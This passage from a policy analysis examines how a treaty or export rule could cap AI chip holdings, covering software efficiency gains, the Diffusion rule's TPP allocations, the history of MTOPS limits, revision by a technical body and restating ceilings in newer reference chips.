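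Holdings grow partly because chips get cheaper and partly because spending rises. According to Epoch AI's figures, the TPP sold per quarter rose about 2.8-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose by 56%, and each dollar bought about 80% more TPP. If spending stopped growing, a fixed TPP ceiling would still become a smaller share of what holders could afford, but more slowly.

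### Software progress

Better software lets a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates how fast this happens. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that never took the same tests, then uses data on training compute to separate the gains from better software from those due to larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

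A sixfold yearly gain in software efficiency is much faster than any of the hardware changes above. A holder with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak needs about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. After a year of sixfold progress, it could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about 5 days. Or it could still train for 29 days and get a better model, though not necessarily one that is six times as good.

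Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues found about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, looking only at the first stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

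A commenter on the LessWrong version of that post objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with much less compute. The commenter expects that excluding these two models would give results similar to earlier work.

That criticism of the headline seems right, but a drafter may want both kinds of estimate. The catch-up rate is relevant if the fear is that a capped country will reproduce what the leading labs could do a year ago, because waste by those labs is then part of the problem. The lower figures are more relevant if the fear is that a capped holder will advance the frontier.

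The choice matters a lot for low ceilings. The draft treaty discussed earlier would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The next table shows how long it would take before a capability that requires 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could be trained within that limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
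| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

#### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

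At the speeds assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under ten months. The real time would probably be longer, because the total includes reinforcement learning, during which the model generates a lot of text and the chips run further below their peak speed. A ceiling of 100,000 H100s would still allow more than enough chips to train models of this kind, if the holder knew how to train them as efficiently as Anthropic does.

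backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some proposals would allow researchers to publish algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. If small clusters are enough, that assumption fails. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models and is consistent with the strongest ones having used more. His reading of the statement is correct, but it helps the drafter only for a while, since next year's software will need less compute for those too.

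Regulators face the same problem with thresholds for training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic originally supported 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a starting point for regulating large developers, but has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026. Software progress of sixfold a year would offset that tenfold cut in about 15 months.

Hardware units can't capture these gains, but measurements of the finished model can capture some of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs base limits partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan likes pretraining loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would miss any gains from that stage.

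### Better algorithms also need chips

One reply is that software progress also depends on AI chips, because researchers use them to test their ideas, and a ceiling would limit those chips too. If so, the sixfold rate reflects progress without a ceiling and would fall once one took effect.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

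Software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same labor (the work of both people and AI systems) and a quarter of the compute, software progress would run at 0.25<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 54%, of its former speed. A company in OpenAI's position would have a quarter of its unrestricted compute after one year under a fixed ceiling. If software would otherwise have become six times as efficient in a year, at 54% of the speed it would become about 2.6 times as efficient (6<sup>0.54</sup>). With a sixteenth of the compute, it would become about 1.7 times as efficient.

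These numbers are only as reliable as the exponents, which are hard to measure. Tadepalli responds to evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence. In Tadepalli's account, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. He argues that a company will also buy more compute for experiments as its researchers become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. He concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger than METR's figure implies.

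Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a stronger version of the same conclusion. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people, has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has compute. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and the growth rate of task length must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of task length, and a holder whose compute stopped growing would eventually stop improving.

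But the model assumes that AI systems can't keep improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Some people at the labs think they could. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He also says that compute remains essential to AI research, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource". The two sides disagree about how far AI labor can replace experiments, and there is little public data to settle the question.

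The unit of the ceiling also affects algorithmic progress, because AI agents doing research run on inference. Under the 8-bit ceiling, replacing H100s with GB300s leaves the same arithmetic for experiments but allows ten times as many agents. If agents did all the research and the holder divided its chips between agents and experiments as before, Greenblatt's formula would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast (10<sup>0.55</sup>). The effect would be smaller in practice because research still depends partly on people. A drafter who wants to slow algorithmic progress still has a good reason to limit inference as well as training.

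Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method saves almost no compute in a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. A holder under a very low ceiling would miss part of the progress leading labs measure. Davidson thinks the effect is small for his question of whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, because he guesses that companies remeasure their progress every few months. It could be much larger for a holder with a thousandth of a leading lab's compute.

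This assumes that the capped holder makes its own discoveries. If a ceiling applies to one country and other countries keep publishing their methods, the capped country can use those methods without running most of the experiments behind them. The slowdown would be greatest under an agreement that covered all the major AI developers.

### How long a tightening lasts

Under the TPP ceiling, replacing H100s with GB300s reduced 8-bit training to two-thirds of its former level. Software 1.5 times as efficient would offset this. That would take less than three months if software efficiency grows sixfold a year, or about five months if it grows 2.6-fold. Rubins would cut 16-bit training by more than half under the same ceiling, and software would make up for that in roughly five to ten months.

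For training, a fixed TPP ceiling can tighten briefly when a new generation of chips arrives, but it will almost certainly loosen over several years. So will a ceiling in 8-bit H100-equivalents or bandwidth. For agents, a TPP ceiling loosens even without new software. The main exception would be a worldwide ceiling low enough to make research very slow. On Greenblatt's formula, a year of software progress would make up for the GB300's effect on 8-bit training unless the compute available for research fell below about 4% of what it would otherwise have been.

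Every fixed ceiling on performance tightens relative to an unrestricted rival. After three years of fourfold annual growth, the rival would own 64 times as much computing power, and it would also have better software. A capped country may therefore be able to train models that nobody could have trained when it signed the treaty and still be right to complain that the ceiling is holding back its industry. If both countries are under the same ceiling, neither has that complaint, and each can still do more with its chips over time.

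## Revising the ceiling: timetables, shares and new reference chips

The effect of a fixed ceiling changes as chips and software improve, so drafters have to plan how to revise the ceiling. They can list future ceilings in the text, tie the ceiling to a changing total, or let a technical body revise it at intervals. The parties may also have to rebase the unit, which means restating the ceiling using a newer chip or a better formula.

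### A timetable set in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule, contained the most detailed timetable so far. Published in the Biden administration's last week, it would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could mostly use an exception. The existing presumption of denial stayed in place for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The new allocations applied to all other countries, including India, Poland and Brazil.

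Each of these countries could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That allocation would cover 13,166 GB300s at a TPP of 60,000 each, 19,750 GB200s, or about 5,600 Rubins, even though a GB200 and a GB300 do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100% if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. After a country reached its allocation, BIS would deny further applications.

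Only chips above the main export thresholds counted toward a country's allocation. The H20 falls below them, so a country could have bought any number of H20s. About 42,000 H20s would have matched the total memory bandwidth of the 50,000 H100s.

The rule also exempted small buyers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. That is equivalent to 1,699 H100s (1,700 would exceed the limit by 800 TPP) or 448 GB300s. A company couldn't multiply the exemption by buying through subsidiaries, because the rule treated the ultimate parent as the buyer.

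Ten unrelated companies in one country could still have imported 807 million TPP, more than the country's whole allocation, if each had used the full exemption for three years. BIS planned to track each country's allocation by totaling the chips it licensed, so exempt chips, which needed no license, would not have counted.

#### Rising allowances for approved operators

Data center operators that met security requirements could apply for "national validated end user" status and receive far more. Each approved operator had a separate allowance in each country, and these allowances rose every quarter until 2027. The table converts the TPP figures into chip counts.

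| Period | Allowance (million TPP) | H100s (approx.) | GB300s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 10,550 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 15,800 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 21,100 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 31,650 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 44,800 |
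| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 58,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 71,200 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

Every allowance is a multiple of the combined TPP of 10,000 H100s, at 15,825 each, so officials almost certainly planned the timetable in H100s and then converted it. Each allowance limited the total TPP of the chips an operator had installed in a country, not its new purchases each quarter. These chips didn't count against the country's own limit of 790 million TPP, and several operators could each have a full allowance in the same country.

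The Bureau of Industry and Security set the allowances about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It wanted to give the industry a predictable three-year plan while keeping the largest clusters in countries it trusted.

The rule's explanation and its legal text differ on how to count a country's chips. In the explanation, BIS planned to total the TPP it licensed "in a given calendar year". The legal text has BIS count cumulatively from 2025. If the limit had applied to each year separately, a country could have received 2.37 billion TPP over the three years, or about 150,000 H100s, which is three times the cumulative limit. The legal text presumably would have prevailed.

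The rules for missing chips were also too lenient. Chips stopped counting against an operator's allowance after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". An operator that had smuggled chips to China could have reported them as lost and bought replacements.

#### Withdrawal

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, about four months into its three-year timetable. That month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests that Morrison Foerster attributes to industry and to US partners and allies. BIS formally rescinded it in the remote-access rule of November 2026, where it notes that it never enforced the earlier rule. The allocations are gone, but a few parts survive, including an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips for other customers.

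A later government can discard a timetable as easily as any other regulation. A treaty would make this harder, though withdrawal clauses are common in arms control. A timetable does protect against delay, because the next step takes effect even if officials are busy or the parties have stopped talking. It also avoids a yearly argument about the size of the increase.

The weakness of a timetable is that it relies on a forecast of how fast the leading clusters will grow. The operator allowance grew eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. Suppose it had started exactly 12 months behind the leading clusters. If those clusters grew fourfold a year, an operator at its limit would have been 18 months behind by early 2027. By the end of that year it would have been 30 months behind, because the allowance stopped rising. If the leading clusters only doubled each year, the operator would have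 caught up by early 2027.

A timetable can raise the ceiling each year if the aim is to keep a holder some distance behind the leaders, but it has to lower the ceiling if the aim is to stop the holder from training more capable models. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 16,700 after one year and 2,800 after two. With threefold growth, it would have to drop to about 33,300 and then 11,100. The two forecasts differ by a factor of four after two years, and under either, a holder at the ceiling would have to give up most of its chips. Few governments would sign such a timetable. A drafter with that aim would do better to limit training runs or research directly.

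### A share of a moving total

The Diffusion rule also set limits for some companies as shares of their own total TPP. An operator from one of the trusted countries could apply for "universal" status, which let it build data centers in most of the world under a single approval. It could then place up to 25% of its total TPP outside the trusted countries, and up to 7% in any one country outside them. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

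A company with the TPP of 1 million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 H100s' worth in India, for example. If the company tripled its TPP, it could have put 210,000 there, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wouldn't have had to forecast that growth or publish a new number. BIS used the same approach in January 2026 when it tied chip exports to China to 50% of American sales.

A ceiling set as a share of the world total protects against a bad forecast, but it doesn't limit growth. Epoch AI estimates that there are more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so a 1% ceiling would be about 150,000. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year, that ceiling would rise to about 390,000 after one year and just over a million after two. A holder at the limit would then have nearly seven times as much computing power, though its share would be the same. A country worried about its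 rank might accept that increase, but someone worried about what AI systems can do shouldn't.

Limits tied to a rival's holdings can encourage growth. Suppose each of two countries may hold up to 10% more chips than the other. If both start with 100,000, one can grow to 110,000, which lets the other grow to 121,000, and so on. After ten increases, the larger stockpile would be about 259,000 chips, and neither country would have broken the limit.

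Setting a ceiling as a share of a total also requires knowing the total. If a country's ceiling were half of Huawei's annual production, Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 would place it between 225,000 and 310,000 H100-equivalents. The country would argue for the high estimate and its rivals for the low one. Secret stockpiles make this worse because hidden chips are left out of the total, which reduces the allowance for honest holders.

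The holder may also be able to influence the total. The Diffusion rule measured shares in TPP, so a company could have raised its limit abroad by replacing GB200s at home with GB300s. The swap would have raised its domestic TPP by 50% without increasing its 8-bit performance.

These problems are smaller if the parties use an audited total from the previous year and add an absolute maximum. For example, the ceiling could be 1% of last year's world total or 300,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is lower. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, 1% of last year's total is only about 0.4% of this year's, so the parties should allow for growth when they choose the percentage.

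### Periodic revision and the MTOPS limits

The United States has spent decades revising a limit on computing performance. From the early 1990s to 2006, it rated computers for export by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). At first, officials treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. They raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

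In 1995 the Clinton administration announced separate limits for groups of countries. The table shows the levels above which exporters needed a license to ship to the group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
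| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit stayed the same for almost four years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half. The government had waited until ordinary business computers were about to exceed the limit, and then had to keep raising it. A 1997 law slowed the process by requiring the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising the level at which exporters had to give advance notice of a sale. The limits announced in February and August 2000 were each followed by a new announcement about 180 days later. Later in 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

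In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that MTOPS was outdated and no longer a valid basis for the controls. It also found that limits on individual machines couldn't stop a country from linking many weaker computers into a powerful cluster. In 2002 it found that the administration hadn't adequately justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, and called for a more thorough analysis of the effects on national security.

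Adjusted peak performance replaced MTOPS in 2006. It multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit speed by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other, then adds the results to give a total in "weighted TeraFLOPS". Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, were typical of specialized supercomputers. The first limit was 0.75 weighted TeraFLOPS, which a machine built from ordinary processors reached at 2.5 TFLOP/s and a vector machine at about 0.83 TFLOP/s.

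The better formula didn't end the revisions. By early 2024 the limit had risen to 70, or 93 times its original level.

Not all these increases were failures. The limits were meant to keep rivals from buying machines they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and there was little point in restricting computers that any office could order. A ceiling on holdings has a different purpose. If its drafters want to limit what a country can do with AI, cheaper, more common chips are no reason to raise it and may be a reason to lower it. But chip sellers will make the same argument for an increase that computer makers made in the 1990s. A revision clause should therefore state what the reviewers must hold constant, such as the time needed for a training run of a given capability or the number of agents a holder can run. Otherwise, they will probably raise the ceiling as chips become cheaper and more common.

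### A technical body with power to revise

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have a standing organization revise the ceiling. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China and can later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. Many countries would join the agreement, but the draft keeps the number needed to modify it small to allow a quick response.

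The limits on training runs could change after the agreement takes effect, which matters because software progress loosens them over time. For hardware, the technical body could normally only propose changes, such as a new definition of an AI chip. In an urgent case, however, it could itself change the size at which a cluster is covered, currently 16 H100-equivalents.

This arrangement protects against developments that a timetable could not cover, such as a training method that works well on small clusters. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is meant to reduce the need for revision. If those restrictions failed, the technical body might have to lower the limits repeatedly, and each cut would be harder to enforce. For example, an H100 server has eight chips, so a limit of four H100-equivalents would bring every such server under monitoring, but Scher and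 colleagues already doubt that inspectors could reliably find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

Revisions could easily deadlock. If a change needs the agreement of both dominant members, it fails whenever one of them expects to gain from the old number. A member that wants a looser ceiling can also benefit from prolonging the discussion. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, six months without a decision increases a holder's training capability as much as raising its ceiling about 2.4-fold.

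A default would remove much of that advantage. The treaty could include a timetable that takes effect automatically unless the council agrees on something else by a certain date. The party that dislikes the default then has a reason to negotiate. Even a modest default, perhaps a cut of 20% a year in what holders may newly install, would be better than none.

The treaty should also separate the routine work of rating new chips from decisions about the size of the ceiling, because a chip's rating can greatly change how many a holder may own. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 if calculated from its 16-bit speed and 140,000 if calculated from its 8-bit speed. A technical body that chose the lower figure would let every holder own more than twice as many Rubins without changing the number in the treaty. The treaty should set the rating rule, allow the body only to apply it, and give any party the right to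 demand a test.

Revising the ceiling quickly also creates a political problem. Countries outside the council would be bound by limits they had no vote on, and they might accept small adjustments but not a halving of their allowance. One compromise would be to let the technical body change the ceiling by up to a tenth each year on its own, allow larger emergency cuts for 90 days, and require the council to approve any that last longer.

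### Changing the reference chip

Rebasing solves the narrower problem that a ceiling in H100-equivalents becomes harder to understand as H100s disappear. The parties may want to restate the ceiling in terms of a chip that people still use, which changes nobody's obligations if done properly.

Suppose the ceiling is 120,000 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP, and the parties want to use the GB300 as the new reference chip. They first convert the ceiling into TPP:

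120,000 × 15,824 = 1,898,880,000

They then divide by the new reference chip's TPP:

1,898,880,000 ÷ 60,000 = 31,648

The new ceiling is 31,648 GB300-equivalents. The table applies it to the two holders from the earlier example. Holder A has 100,000 H100s and 50,000 H20s, and Holder B has 40,000 GB300s and 20,000 A100s.

| | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents | GB300-equivalents | Share of the ceiling |
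|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1,898.9 | 120,000 | 31,648 | 100% |
| Holder A | 1,700.8 | 107,500 | 28,300 | 90% |
| Holder B | 2,499.8 | 158,000 | 41,700 | 132% |

The ceiling and every holding fall by the same factor, so A still complies and B is still 32% over. If any party's share of the ceiling (last column) changes, the rebasing is not honest, because the parties have changed something besides the reference chip.

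The easiest mistake is to convert the ceiling with one measure and rate the chips with another. A GB300 has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, and many published tables use that ratio. An official who divided 120,000 by 2.53 would get a new ceiling of about 47,500 GB300-equivalents. If inspectors still rated chips by TPP, this ceiling would allow 2.85 billion TPP, 50% more than before. Holder B, with 41,700, would then comply. A legislator comparing 120,000 with 47,500 might think the ceiling had tightened.

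The opposite mistake is as serious. If the parties correctly calculated the limit as 31,648 from TPP but inspectors then rated chips by 8-bit speed, A and B would each count as holding about 42,500 GB300-equivalents. Both would be about a third over the limit, even though A had complied the day before and had bought no chips since.

Rounding 31,648 GB300s up to 32,000 would add 352 chips to each holder's allowance, with a combined TPP of 21 million, nearly twice the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule. The parties could avoid this by keeping the ceiling in TPP in the legal text and giving the number of reference chips only as an illustration.

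### Changing the formula

The parties will sometimes have good reason to change the measure itself, as the United States did when it replaced MTOPS. No single factor then converts the old ceiling into the new one, because the new formula raises some chips' ratings more than others'.

Redefining a unit is most dangerous when its name and the ceiling's number stay the same. If a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents switched from 16-bit speed to TPP, an H100 would still count as one, so a holder with only H100s would be unaffected. But the number of GB300s allowed would fall from about 39,600 to 26,400, and the number of Rubins from 24,700 to 11,300. A change can also loosen the ceiling for some holders. When Epoch AI moved from 16-bit to 8-bit speed, its rating for Google's TPU v4 halved, so the same ceiling would have allowed twice as many of those chips.

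The parties can try to choose a new number that keeps the ceiling's strictness the same, but they have to decide for which holders to keep it the same. Suppose the old ceiling is 110,000 H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed, and holders A and B are just below it, at about 107,500 and 107,400. The parties then switch to TPP, which also counts fast 4-bit arithmetic.

| How the parties choose the new ceiling | New ceiling (H100-equivalents by TPP) | Holder A's share | Holder B's share |
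|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A's share the same | 110,000 | 98% | 144% |
| Keep B's share the same | 161,900 | 66% | 98% |
| Keep the share of their combined stockpile the same | 135,900 | 79% | 116% |

Under the first choice, B has to give up chips it owned legally. Under the second, A can expand by half. The third still puts B over the limit and lets A grow by about a quarter, although it looks fair. An engineer can calculate the effects of all three but can't determine which is right, so changing the formula needs the same approval as changing the ceiling.

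Before they vote, the parties should recalculate every declared stockpile under both formulas, using the same dated list of chip ratings, and share the results. They should also test a few imaginary stockpiles of a single kind of chip, including chips that nobody owns in large numbers yet. Holders A and B had almost identical totals under the old formula, but neither owns any Rubins. Changing from 8-bit speed to TPP makes almost no difference to how much each Rubin counts toward the ceiling, so a holder planning to buy Rubins would want the 161,900 figure, which would let it own about 18,300, compared with 12,400 under the old formula.

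Holders that a new formula puts over the limit will need time to comply. For a year or two, the parties could let them keep the chips they already own but forbid them to add any. During that period, inspectors should report totals under both formulas, so that a holder can't choose the one that gives the lower total.
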